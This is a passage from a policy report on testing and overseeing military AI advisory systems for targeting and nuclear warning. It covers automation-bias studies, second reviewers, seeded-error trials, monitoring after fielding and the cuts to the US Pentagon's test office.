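The workshop produced participants' reflections, not measured error rates. Every group also played the rounds in the same order, so any improvement in the third round could have come from practice. Pogrebna and Paul's account of how errors build up is still a good basis for a test. It divides a crisis into detection, interpretation, discussion and decision, and mistakes carry over from each stage to the next. Evaluators could introduce one false detection at the start and record at which stage, if any, someone removes it.

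| Study | People tested | Role of AI | Does it show how AI advice affects people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tao | 113, mostly non-experts | Controlled advice presented as AI output | Yes, in one test crisis |
| Lamparth and colleagues | 214 experts | Models played the same game separately | No |
| Payne | None | Models played both leaders | No |
| Pogrebna and Paul | Specialists in a workshop | Simulated advice and disruption | Only through participants' reflections |

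### Reviews that include the operators

A nuclear fail-safe review is a comprehensive, independent and periodic check that nuclear weapons and related systems are as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. In Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, Isabelle Williams argues that every country with nuclear weapons needs reviews that cover AI. She thinks a promise to keep a human in the loop isn't enough if leaders depend on AI assessments, or if AI speeds up events so much that leaders need AI to keep up. Earlier reviews could assume that systems behave largely as designed and that tests can validate them, but she warns that both assumptions may fail for AI.

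Shanahan would extend the review beyond nuclear command to ordinary sensors, intelligence systems and tools such as the computer-vision models in Project Maven. That would make the review much larger, but whether two warnings are independent may depend on software that no nuclear headquarters owns. Reviewers with access to classified designs are also better placed than anyone running a trial to find a component that two sensors share.

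The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* proposes assessing operators along with the AI. It calls for tests in conditions as close as possible to real use, for example when operators are tired, distracted or under pressure. Simulated attacks on the AI would also test how its operators behave. The Pentagon's AI office and Strategic Command would carry out the assessments. Both know the systems, but Strategic Command would be judging equipment that it operates and wants to modernise, so the arrangement would not meet Williams's condition of independence unless outside reviewers took part.

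The 2026 roundtable similarly favoured evaluating people and AI together as a team, including how they handle false alarms and deliberate manipulation. One panellist also defended delay, arguing that slower human channels leave time for diplomacy and restraint.

None of these proposals sets a pass mark. A review could start with questions that have definite answers, such as whether officers can name the sources behind a warning and whether any two of those sources share software. Reviewers would have to repeat these questions after major updates, since an update could merge two feeds that were separate when the officers last trained.

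### What substitutes can show about a head of state

Students, officers and retired officials can all stand in for a president in experiments, but their error rates may differ from a president's. There is no good reason to think a president would follow Tao's AI 31.4% of the time. In Schwartz and Horowitz's experiments, for example, automating a nuclear threat made the British public think a strike was more likely but barely changed the estimates of members of parliament.

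Warning officers' failures in tests are probably a better guide to how a president would perform than their successes. If trained officers cannot tell from a display whether two reports share a source, a president with less training and only a few minutes is unlikely to manage it. Officers' success doesn't show that a president could do it, because the officers have practised with the equipment.

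Testing the actual leader would provide only limited evidence of their judgement. A president who judged five simulated warnings correctly could still have an error rate as high as 45%, and ruling out a rate above 1% would take about 300 exercises without a mistake. The results would also not apply to the next leader. A few exercises are still worthwhile because they can reveal that a president misunderstands what "high confidence" means or does not know that waiting is an option.

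The people who brief the president are better test subjects than the president, because there are more of them and the president depends on what they pass on. Evaluators can give each briefer a warning with a known false-alarm rate and one sensor that has not reported an attack, and have someone else play the president. They can then check whether the briefer mentions both the false-alarm rate and the silent sensor. If half the briefers leave out the sensor, even a president with excellent judgement would often decide without knowing about it.

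A government can also reduce the number of false warnings that reach its leader by requiring two sensors to agree before anyone presents options for retaliation. With the error rates assumed here, and if the sensors' errors are independent, this would cut false alarms from one day in 10,000 to one in 100 million. It would also raise the share of attacks that fail to trigger the procedure from 1% to about 2%.

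## Reducing the failures a trial exposes

In the earlier building trial, delaying the software's label might have prevented the six misses the label caused, but not the other eight. A headquarters therefore needs to know which failure its trial exposed before it pays for a remedy.

| What the trial shows | Remedy to try first | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Officers abandon right answers after seeing the advice | Ask for their own judgement first | Time, and more rejections of sound advice |
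| Officers never open the evidence that contradicts the advice | Show it on the main screen, with its age and source | A more crowded screen |
| Officers trust doubtful and sound advice equally | Withhold doubtful advice, and practise with the system's failures | Officers may read silence as "nothing there" |
| Officers miss errors even without the software | Practise the task by hand, or supply better data | Hours away from operational work |
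| Second reviewers almost never reverse the first | Hide the first decision | More disagreements to settle |
| Officers catch errors only when unhurried | Limit approvals per hour | Fewer targets |
| Officers notice errors and approve anyway | Protect those who refuse | More false rejections |

Most of the experimental evidence comes from medicine and online tasks. A headquarters can use it to choose which remedies to try, but not to predict how many errors each would prevent there.

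### Asking for the officer's judgement first

An officer who records that a building is a school before seeing the software's answer will at least notice if the software calls it a barracks. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested several designs that make people think before accepting advice, such as having them answer first or wait for the AI's suggestion. Online participants looked at pictures of meals and identified the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, helped by a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. When the AI was wrong, participants who saw its suggestion and explanation immediately followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% for those using the slower designs. The slower designs raised the share of right answers on these questions from 8% to 27%, which closed a little under half of the gap to the 49% that people scored without AI.

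The fast and slow designs were about equally accurate across all the questions (56% and 57%), but participants found the slow ones more complex. People also tend to stick to an answer once they have given it. In the datasets that *Beyond AI advice* analysed, people whose first answer conflicted with correct AI advice adopted it only 34% of the time. A headquarters that asks people for their own judgement before showing them the AI's advice will probably see them reject some correct recommendations.

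Order matters for written summaries too. *First Impressions* (2026) found that AI summaries of consumer reviews influenced people most when they read the summary first. People who had already read the reviews often did not change their opinion. An intelligence officer could similarly read two or three original reports before the summary. Reading them uses up some of the time the summary saves, so this makes most sense for reports that could lead to the use of force.

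Officers also need a way to record that they are unsure before they see the AI's advice. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants declined to answer 35% of the time without AI advice and 1% of the time with it. Paying them for correct answers raised the rate with advice only to 7%, although it also made them override the AI more often and improved their accuracy. Officers may therefore rarely use an "unsure" button placed under a recommendation.

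### Showing evidence, confidence and doubt

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people to check whether AI-written sentences were true, with help from an AI fact-checker. People relied on the fact-checker too much when it showed its verdict, reasoning and confidence. When it showed only search results and quotations, it helped people when it was right and did not hurt them when it was wrong, at least on the sentences where its confidence was lowest. As people improved with practice, however, the evidence stopped helping, and the versions that showed a verdict became harmful. A headquarters should therefore retest a display that tested well after a few months.

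The fact-checker's confidence scores were fairly accurate, but displaying them still contributed to over-reliance. Scores may be more useful for deciding which cases a person should review than for persuading that person.

The argument for showing the age and source of data rests mainly on accidents such as the Minab strike, where evidence of the school existed but was in another system. The change is cheap, and the two-screen trial described earlier could measure its effect. Officers would also need to know when data is too old to rely on. A warning on every image older than a month would be useless if most images were older than that.

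A screen can also show the best evidence against the system's recommendation. Jain and colleagues review earlier studies in which contrastive explanations, which set the recommendation against an alternative, reduced over-reliance but increased under-reliance. Such a display could help an officer who rarely acts on doubts, such as the one with a criterion of 1.27, but it could lead an officer who already rejects too many sound recommendations to reject even more.

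### Why explanations can increase reliance on wrong advice

Designers add explanations to help people spot faulty reasoning, but an explanation gives people another reason to believe the answer. Peh and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people accept more of the AI's recommendations, whether right or wrong. With explanations, people working with the AI were no more accurate than when they saw only its answer and confidence.

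The same effect can look like an improvement. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the rate of calibrated reliance rose from 61.8% to 66.9% when people saw explanations and separate advice for each type of data, mostly because they agreed with the AI more often. They barely improved at telling right advice from wrong. Agreeing more often raised the score because an override was more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one. A supplier could truthfully advertise the higher score even though users caught fewer of the AI's mistakes.

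Explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's output is easier than doing the task alone, according to the research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026). If software draws a box around a missile launcher, an officer can check the result by looking inside the box. If its explanation is that a building's "pattern of activity" resembles that of a command post, the officer would have to repeat the analysis to check it, and may instead accept it because it sounds plausible.

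Who takes part in a trial also affects its results. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The four all tested experts on tasks from their own work, while five of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the answer. This suggests that trained officers may be less prone to automation bias, though an officer with a quota has much the same incentive to finish quickly as an online worker.

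### Withholding doubtful advice

If a system can detect when it is likely to be wrong, it could withhold its prediction and leave the decision to the officer. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 259 clinicians who chose treatments for patients with breathing problems. On the conditions that the AI tended to get wrong, the clinicians' decisions were 62% accurate without AI and 50% accurate with its wrong predictions. When the system replaced those predictions with a notice that it deferred to the clinician, accuracy was 55%.

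Most of the remaining harm came from omissions. Clinicians failed to treat 31% of the conditions that needed treatment when working alone, and 42% when the AI withheld its prediction. They may have taken a withheld prediction to mean that the condition was absent, even though they had confirmed beforehand that it did not mean this. An officer could make the same mistake if software labelled three buildings on a map and left a fourth blank.

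The experiment's design also favored the remedy, because the researchers knew the right diagnoses and withheld every wrong prediction, which no real system could do. On the other hand, clinicians who had used such tools before returned to their unaided accuracy, so training might remove much of the problem. Wording may also help. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) found that the message a system uses to hand over a decision can affect people's accuracy.

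Withholding some advice can also change how people treat the rest. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), an AI withheld financial advice at random. People who considered themselves experts then accepted more of the remaining advice, while others tended to accept less. All the advice was sound, so accepting more of it did no harm. But officers who consider themselves experts might also accept more of the bad advice that a real system fails to withhold.

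### Training people on the system's failures

Experience with the task does not fully protect people against wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives figures for the mammogram experiment mentioned earlier, in which 27 radiologists saw suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were accurate 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

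Training therefore has to include the system's mistakes. Skitka's students followed fewer wrong instructions after explicit training about automation errors, and Tao's participants who had seen the AI fail launched a nuclear strike about as rarely as those without AI. One dramatic failure may also teach people to distrust everything the system recommends, so a practice set should contain mostly sound recommendations and several kinds of error. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which proposes conditions for human review of AI in software security, recommends planting faults for reviewers to find and tracking how many they catch over time.

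Those records can also give officers feedback on their own reliance. Officers who reject 5% of recommendations may think they are careful enough until a supervisor shows them that they missed 70% of the errors. Even expecting feedback can help. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), people who monitored automation with a partner and expected only a team assessment found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, so the pairs gained nothing from the second person. People with partners who expected individual feedback performed about as well as those working alone, and their pairs did better than individuals. A headquarters could give officers their figures privately, because officers who fear for a promotion may start rejecting anything slightly doubtful.

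To keep manual skills, *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends regular practice without the AI and periodic tests of how many faults reviewers catch unaided. One manual shift in every 20 would take 5% of an officer's working time. Training can still include AI. In a cancer-diagnosis experiment, *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), people were right 67.8% of the time without AI, 75.5% with AI during the task, and 81.3% with AI during both training and the task. These overall scores do not show whether the training also made people better at catching the AI's mistakes.

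### Adding a second reviewer

Suppose an officer and a second reviewer each miss 70% of the software's errors. If they miss errors independently, 49% of the errors (0.7 × 0.7) get past both. If the second reviewer always follows the officer, 70% get past and the second review catches no additional errors. If the second reviewer follows the officer on half the files and judges the other half independently, about 60% get past.

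Hiding the first decision from the second reviewer prevents copying, but both can still make the same mistake. Suppose ten of the 20 errors are impossible to see in the file because its images are old, and each reviewer misses 40% of the other ten. Each reviewer then misses 14 errors, or 70%. Both miss all ten invisible errors and an average of 1.6 of the others, so 58% get through instead of the 49% expected if all their misses were independent.

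Now suppose the second reviewer gets a recent image from another source and misses only 40% of all 20 errors. On average, four invisible errors and 1.6 others get past both reviewers, or 28% of the total. In this example, a second reviewer with a different source catches far more errors than one who looks at the same file.

In practice, reviewers make some of the same mistakes. In *Tool and Trainer?*, majority votes by people without AI were right 70.5% of the time, compared with the 75.6% expected if their errors had been independent. Showing both reviewers the software's recommendation can increase the number of mistakes they share. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, a study of eye photographs, points out that arbitration can correct an AI's errors only if the human readers do not share them. The second reviewer should therefore make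 an initial judgement without seeing the officer's decision or the software's recommendation.

Cymek (2024) tested blind checking in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*. Participants searched noisy images for a rare target letter. People working alone found 40% of the targets, while pairs whose members could not see each other's marks found 71%. The pairs took about twice as long and raised nearly twice as many false alarms.

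In another experiment, the second searcher could see marks that seemed to come from a very reliable partner and spent 7.0 seconds on each image, while the first searcher spent 8.9. When the partner's marks stopped appearing, these pairs still found about six of the nine targets, compared with three for people working alone. A second reviewer who can see the first decision may therefore be less thorough but still useful.

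Evidence from hospitals supports the same conclusion, but less clearly. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) analysed the screening of 1.1 million women in England. For women attending for the first time, second readers agreed with a colleague's decision to recall the patient 74.7% of the time when they could see it and 69.8% when they could not. Blinding the second reader made no clear difference to the number of cancers found, perhaps because other readers settled disagreements. A Dutch study cited in the paper, in which nobody settled disagreements, found that blind reading detected 83% of cancers and non-blind reading 76%.

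Second reviewers will probably copy the first reviewer more often when that person outranks them. De Vries, Staff and colleagues (2023) found in *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* that second readers agreed more often with first readers more experienced than themselves, although this had no detectable effect on cancer detection. A headquarters could hide the first reviewer's name or have the lower-ranking reviewer decide first.

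Second reviewers also create more false alarms. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, second readers found 82 additional cancers in 99,013 mammograms but recalled 612 more women, so they recalled about 6.5 women without cancer for each extra cancer found. In targeting, the equivalent would be delaying several sound strikes for each wrong one stopped.

A less demanding arrangement is for an officer and the software to judge each case separately, and to call in a second officer only when they disagree. *Beyond AI advice* simulated this with ten existing datasets, and a second person was needed in 22–49% of cases. The arrangement was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than showing people the AI's advice. But when the AI was wrong, it was about 12 points less accurate, because the second person often made the same mistake as the AI and together they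 outvoted the first person. For strikes, a headquarters could treat any disagreement as a reason to stop and investigate, instead of settling it by majority vote.

### Limiting approvals and protecting refusals

A limit on approvals per hour protects the time officers need. With the invented figures used earlier, lowering the limit from six files an hour to two would cut missed errors from 30% to 10%, but also cut output by two-thirds. The AutoPractices Project's *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026), developed with 49 specialists, recommends limits on the speed of decision-making. However, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) notes mixed evidence on time pressure, with some studies finding more reliance on automation under time limits and others finding less. A headquarters should test a limit before adopting it, and make sure commanders don't treat "no more than six an hour"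 as an instruction to approve six.

If a competent reviewer needs more time than the situation allows, *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends taking the action out of the approval queue and controlling it through limits set in advance. This is more honest than asking for an approval that nobody has time to consider.

Protecting officers who refuse addresses a different problem, in which officers notice errors but don't act on them. The rules follow from the earlier requirement that officers have the authority to refuse: refusals need no extra paperwork, nobody can overrule them without new evidence, and appraisals don't depend on approval counts. The case for these rules rests more on reasoning about incentives than on experiments, but a trial can test them. If they work, the criterion c should fall while d′ stays about the same, because officers will be more willing to report errors but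 no better at recognising them.

### Does checking give away the speed?

Armed forces buy this software largely to act faster, and most of these remedies slow them down. Spending ten more minutes reviewing each of 1,000 recommendations would take about 167 hours, more than a full day's work for 20 reviewers. A mobile missile launcher could leave while two officers compare their assessments, and people might die as a result.

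A common proposal is that a headquarters reserve extra checks for irreversible or doubtful cases. The AutoPractices Project similarly recommends more human intervention where the risk is higher. Reserving checks for irreversible actions saves a lot of time in the early stages of targeting, where mistakes can be corrected. Pointing a drone's camera at the wrong building, for example, wastes only a few minutes. It saves no time at the final approval, because every strike is irreversible and would need the extra check. At that stage, a headquarters would do better to consider how much harm a delay would do. A strike on a building that has stood in the same place for ten years can usually wait for another check, but a strike on a launcher that is preparing to fire cannot.

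Having people check only the cases where software is least confident works only as well as its confidence scores predict its errors. Jain and colleagues' AI fact-checker correctly judged 87.7% of 1,918 sentences. When people took over the 280 sentences on which it was least confident, accuracy rose to 89.3%, and to 91.3% when they also saw the evidence it had found. Their figures imply that those 280 sentences contained only about 111 of its 236 errors, and that about 125 were in sentences nobody rechecked because the AI was more confident about them.

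Suppose a targeting system makes 50 errors in 1,000 recommendations, and 47% of those errors are in the 150 most doubtful cases, as with the fact-checker. Suppose also that officers and second reviewers each miss 70% of errors, independently of each other.

| Second review | Reviewing time | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 hours | 35 |
| The 150 most doubtful cases | 25 hours | 30 |
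| All 1,000 cases | 167 hours | 25 |

Reserving the check achieves nearly half the benefit and takes 15% of the time. The headquarters could spend another eight hours checking 50 cases chosen at random from the remaining 850. These extra checks would stop few errors but might reveal that the software is often wrong when it reports high confidence.

Even with the full second review, half the errors get through because both reviewers are poor at finding them. If better evidence on the screen cut the first officers' miss rate from 70% to 35%, only about 18 errors would get through, even without a second review. If officers could examine that evidence in the time they already have, this would not slow the headquarters.

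## Deciding whether to field a system and checking it in use

Suppose the headquarters has added the date of the latest image to its approval screen, and 22 officers using the new screen missed 11 of 110 seeded errors, or 10%. If the software makes 50 errors in 1,000 recommendations, officers would let about five through. But a trial of that size can't rule out a miss rate of about 20%, which would let ten through. At 20 recommendations a day, the headquarters would approve a wrong strike every ten days if officers missed 10% of errors, and every five days if they missed 20%. A commander who reads only that officers caught 90% of errors might accept a risk that he or she would refuse if the report also stated how often wrong strikes would be approved.

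### From trial results to permission

Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, propose a way to set out such a decision. They work at the Pentagon's AI office and two research organisations that advise it. In their framework, developers write an assurance case, a structured argument that links a claim to the evidence for it. The main claim is that, within its defined scope, the system will do its job without unacceptable risk. The table shows some smaller claims that the headquarters would need to support.

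| Claim | Evidence | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| The software is wrong in at most 5% of recommendations | Tests on files the supplier has never seen | Wartime files may be harder |
| Officers miss at most 20% of its errors | The trial with 22 officers | All the seeded errors were outdated files |
| Officers will work as they did in the trial | A staffing plan and a limit of six files an hour | A crisis could double the workload |
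| Someone will notice if any of this changes | A monitoring plan | The monitors may report to a commander who wants more targets |

The second claim needs the most work. If only 30 of the software's 50 errors come from outdated files, the trial provides no evidence of how often officers catch the other 20.

A system should be approved only for the conditions in which it was tested. If officers in the trial reviewed fixed buildings at six files an hour, the approval should cover that task at that pace, not moving vehicles at 20 an hour. Where possible, engineers should build these limits into the software, because a busy commander can easily ignore a limit that exists only on paper.

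Kapusta and colleagues acknowledge that no system is free of risk, so somebody has to accept the risk that remains. This should be a named person rather than a committee, whose members can each assume that another has read the evidence. That person needs the authority to refuse to field the system, and should see any objections from the testers in the testers' own words. It also helps if the person's next promotion doesn't depend on meeting the delivery date.

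The same document should state what would lead the headquarters to withdraw the system. Agreeing on this is easier before fielding, when nobody yet depends on the software. For example, the headquarters could plant 20 errors a month and suspend use if officers miss five or more. If officers still miss 10% on average, chance alone would trigger a suspension in about 4% of months. If their miss rate rose to 30%, the rule would trigger a suspension in the first month about 76% of the time. A stricter rule would catch more real declines but cause more needless suspensions. The headquarters can follow either rule only if the staff can still do the work without the software or have an earlier version to go back to.

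### What a clean result proves

Sometimes officers catch every seeded error. If their true miss rate is p, the chance that they miss nothing in n independent trials is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

If officers miss 5% of errors, their chance of a perfect score in 60 trials is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. After a perfect score, evaluators can therefore be 95% confident that the true miss rate is below about 5%. The rate might be 1% or zero, but evaluators can't conclude that from this result. When officers miss no errors in n trials, the highest plausible miss rate is roughly 3 ÷ n.

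| Seeded errors, all caught | Highest plausible miss rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A single miss in 60 trials raises the limit from 5% to about 8%. The limit also rises if the trials are not independent. If 12 officers each face five errors, and the correlation between an officer's results is 0.2, the 60 results provide only as much information as about 33 independent trials, and the limit is about 9% even with no misses.

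Ruling out a miss rate of one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. If each trial is a seeded error, one in every 20 files contains one, and each file takes five minutes to review, the test requires 5,000 hours of reviewing. A large army could do that much testing for a routine task, but nobody could stage 3,000 realistic nuclear crises.

For rare and grave decisions, evaluators can use trials to find faults but not to prove that serious mistakes are rare enough. The case for safety has to rest mainly on other things, such as safeguards that catch mistakes. Two independent checks that each miss 5% of errors would together miss only 0.25%, and a rule that someone must confirm a doubtful warning can stop a mistake before forces react.

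Nobody has shown that unaided officers miss fewer than one error in 1,000 either, so it would be unfair to demand such proof only for officers who use AI. But if engineers can't rule out that the software could disable several existing checks at once, keeping it out of the decision is the safer choice, even if no trial showed a failure.

### Monitoring after fielding

A trial tests particular officers using a particular version of the software, but afterwards people become used to the system, the enemy adapts and suppliers send updates. Kapusta and colleagues therefore make a declaration of assurance conditional on continued checking. The headquarters could monitor six things, but staff can game or misread all of them.

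| What to monitor | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Approval times | Reviews too short for any real checking | Officers leave files open while doing something else |
| Override rates by operator and hour | An officer, or the end of a night shift, with almost no refusals | Officers refuse a few unimportant targets to look careful |
| Seeded errors in real work | Whether officers still catch errors | Colleagues warn each other, or learn what a planted file looks like |
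| Audits of accepted and refused advice | Errors that nobody noticed, and sound targets that officers refused | Auditors rely on the same old images as the officers did |
| Incident reports | Kinds of failure that no trial included | A unit that punishes mistakes receives few reports |
| New trials after a change | Whether the old results still apply | The supplier describes a major update as minor |

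Override rates are simple to collect but easy to over-interpret. If officers normally refuse 5% of recommendations, a careful officer who reviews 40 in a shift still has about a 13% chance of refusing none. Over 200 recommendations, that chance is less than one in 10,000, so refusing none would be a reason to talk to the officer. A falling rate across the whole headquarters could mean that the software has improved or that officers have stopped checking. Seeded errors can help distinguish the two, because officers who still check will keep catching them.

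Planting test cases in real work is also the most dangerous of these measures, since an officer might approve a strike on a planted target. The software has to block every planted file before it reaches a weapon, and someone outside the shift has to confirm that it did. Officers may also dismiss a strange but genuine warning as another test, so a nuclear warning centre should use planted alarms only in exercises and keep them off its live screens.

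Audits can find errors that officers and software both missed, but small audits usually won't. If ten of 1,000 accepted recommendations were wrong, a random sample of 50 would have about a 40% chance of including at least one. Raising that chance to 95% would take a sample of about 260. Auditors should choose the files themselves and check them against newer or independent evidence. They should also examine rejected recommendations, or the headquarters won't learn how many of those were sound.

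The Pentagon's manual on operational tests of AI already requires programmes to write a monitoring plan and to decide in advance what will trigger new tests after fielding. It also requires test organisations to help detect changes in the incoming data and to support the ability to return to an earlier version if performance becomes a problem. If a supplier hosts the language model, the buyer would also need a contract that forbids unannounced updates. Otherwise, officers could unknowingly start a shift with a different model from the one in the trial.

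### The American test office

The office that issued this manual, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, has since lost most of its staff. Congress created it in 1983, after scandals over weapons that had failed in tests or in combat, and its director reports to both the defence secretary and Congress. Former acquisition chiefs told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the office had a reputation for telling the truth, even when a service gave a rosier account of its own programme (*Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*).

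In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational test and evaluation office to cut its civilian staff to 30. According to the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), he considered some of the office's work redundant or not required by law, and thought it slowed the delivery of good systems to the troops. He expected the cut to save $300 million a year. *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon* (Albon, 2025) cites unnamed sources who said that the office's plan to oversee tests of the Golden Dome missile shield had partly prompted the decision.

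Before the order, the office had 126 authorised civilian posts, of which 106 were filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Staffing has recovered a little since the cuts, and a breakdown in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) adds up to 45 posts in January 2026. The number of programmes on the office's oversight list fell from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025. Staff cuts don't explain the whole fall, because some programmes left the list when the department cancelled or merged them.

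GAO found that the reorganisation streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. Staff told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, work outside their expertise, or both. The order also ended support from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit that manages the department's raw test data. Staff said that losing access to the data hampered their work for about two months.

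The office covers little new technology. Scanlon (2026) reports in Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* that in February 2026 the office's list included only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on a fast-track route to fielding, and that by May the office had also missed a deadline to tell Congress how the cuts had affected testing. These figures concern weapon programmes of all kinds, so they don't show how closely anyone examines software that only gives advice.

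The Pentagon's AI office has a wider view of such software but is less independent. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* counts 378 uses of AI across the department and says the office's Responsible AI Division was responsible for speeding up adoption as well as assessing and monitoring systems. These aims can support each other, because officers may be more willing to adopt a well-tested tool. But if superiors judge the office by adoption, it has a reason to overlook a disappointing trial.

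The Pentagon's AI oversight office is also short of staff, having filled only three of its ten authorised posts for responsible AI by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), which summarises GAO's findings, adds that the department's responsible-AI council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. The Marine Corps told GAO that it had no responsible-AI tools on its classified networks, and the Air Force complained that suppliers revealed too little about their models. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and address the staff shortage.

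### The 2026 strategy and the case for speed

In the AI strategy that Hegseth signed in January 2026, the Department of War (2026), as the administration now calls the Pentagon, states that "speed wins". The strategy lists test and evaluation among the areas where officials must remove "blockers". A Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly can waive non-statutory requirements, presumably including parts of the testing manual. The department wants to deploy new commercial models within 30 days of their public release. One of its seven leading projects is to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

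Supporters argue that delay also harms people. The strategy describes military AI as a race and says that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Annett and Giordano report in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, has said the department used too little AI in the past. A year-old model may make errors that its successor would avoid. Operators in the field also find problems that test planners did not foresee, and the strategy calls for collecting their feedback within days and updating systems faster than an enemy can adapt.

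There is a serious argument that delaying approval of the software could lead to avoidable mistakes. Suppose staff approve 12 wrong strikes in every 1,000 decisions without the software and eight with it. Delaying approval would then lead to four avoidable mistakes per 1,000 decisions. But the headquarters would know these figures only if someone had tested staff both with and without the software. If the figures were reversed, fielding it early would add four mistakes per 1,000 decisions.

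Learning from use works well when errors soon become obvious. A logistics officer finds out within days that a forecast of fuel demand was wrong, but an officer who approves a strike may never learn who was in the building, so thousands of uses might produce no useful feedback. Under the strategy, the AI office must track speed of deployment, usage and effect on missions, and the last two are the main basis for future funding. These measures could make the problem worse, because a tool would score well on usage even if officers approved its output without reading it.

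A headquarters with prepared files and a standing group of officers could finish testing within the 30-day target. Giving 22 officers 100 files each, at five minutes a file, takes about 183 hours in total, or just over one working day per officer. The headquarters would need fresh seeded errors each time, and it would have to test officers using the new model, not just the model, because officers may check a better model less carefully.

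### Britain and other states

Britain's Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, its directive on dependable AI, in November 2024. The directive requires the main defence organisations to appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, and it sends more serious risks to more senior people for approval. This comes closer than the American strategy to naming a person who must answer for the decision. But the directive governs process, so a senior officer could follow it without knowing how many errors British operators miss.

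Much less is public about how other states decide to field such systems. A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions requires many of them to check whether a new weapon is lawful, but they need not publish the result, and the rule may not cover software that only advises. The Israeli army has not published its approval logs from Gaza, and there is too little public information on Chinese and Russian practice to support a comparison.

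### What outsiders can verify

Even in the United States, outsiders can now see less. By 31 July 2026, the test office had removed all its unclassified annual reports from its website, according to a letter from two Democratic members of Congress published by Senator Warren's office (2026). The law requires the director to give Congress an unclassified version of any restricted report, and the two members argue that the public should have it too. The watchdog group POGO has archived the old reports, but outsiders still depend on the office to release new ones.

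Some secrecy is reasonable, because an enemy who learned that officers overlook outdated images of schools could hide weapons beside a school. But a government could publish how many operators took part in the trial, how many errors they faced, who designed the trial, who accepted the risk and whether the software has changed since. None of this would reveal which errors operators miss. Auditors with security clearance could read the full results and publish a short statement on whether the results met the requirement. Readers would still have to trust the auditors, who would need to be independent of the department that wants the system.

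Rival states have a harder time checking human control over each other's systems, because satellite images can reveal the number of missile silos but not whether an officer has time to question a warning. Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for agreements that turn the principle of human launch authority into operational safeguards.

States benefit when each other's officers can recognise a false alarm, so they could start by exchanging test methods, which reveal little about their weaknesses. They could then describe which warnings require confirmation from a second sensor, or invite observers to an exercise that uses fictional data and a copy of the real screens. The observers could see whether officers open the evidence and whether anyone can stop the process. They could not confirm that the real command post uses the same software, or that its staff would follow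 the procedure in a crisis.
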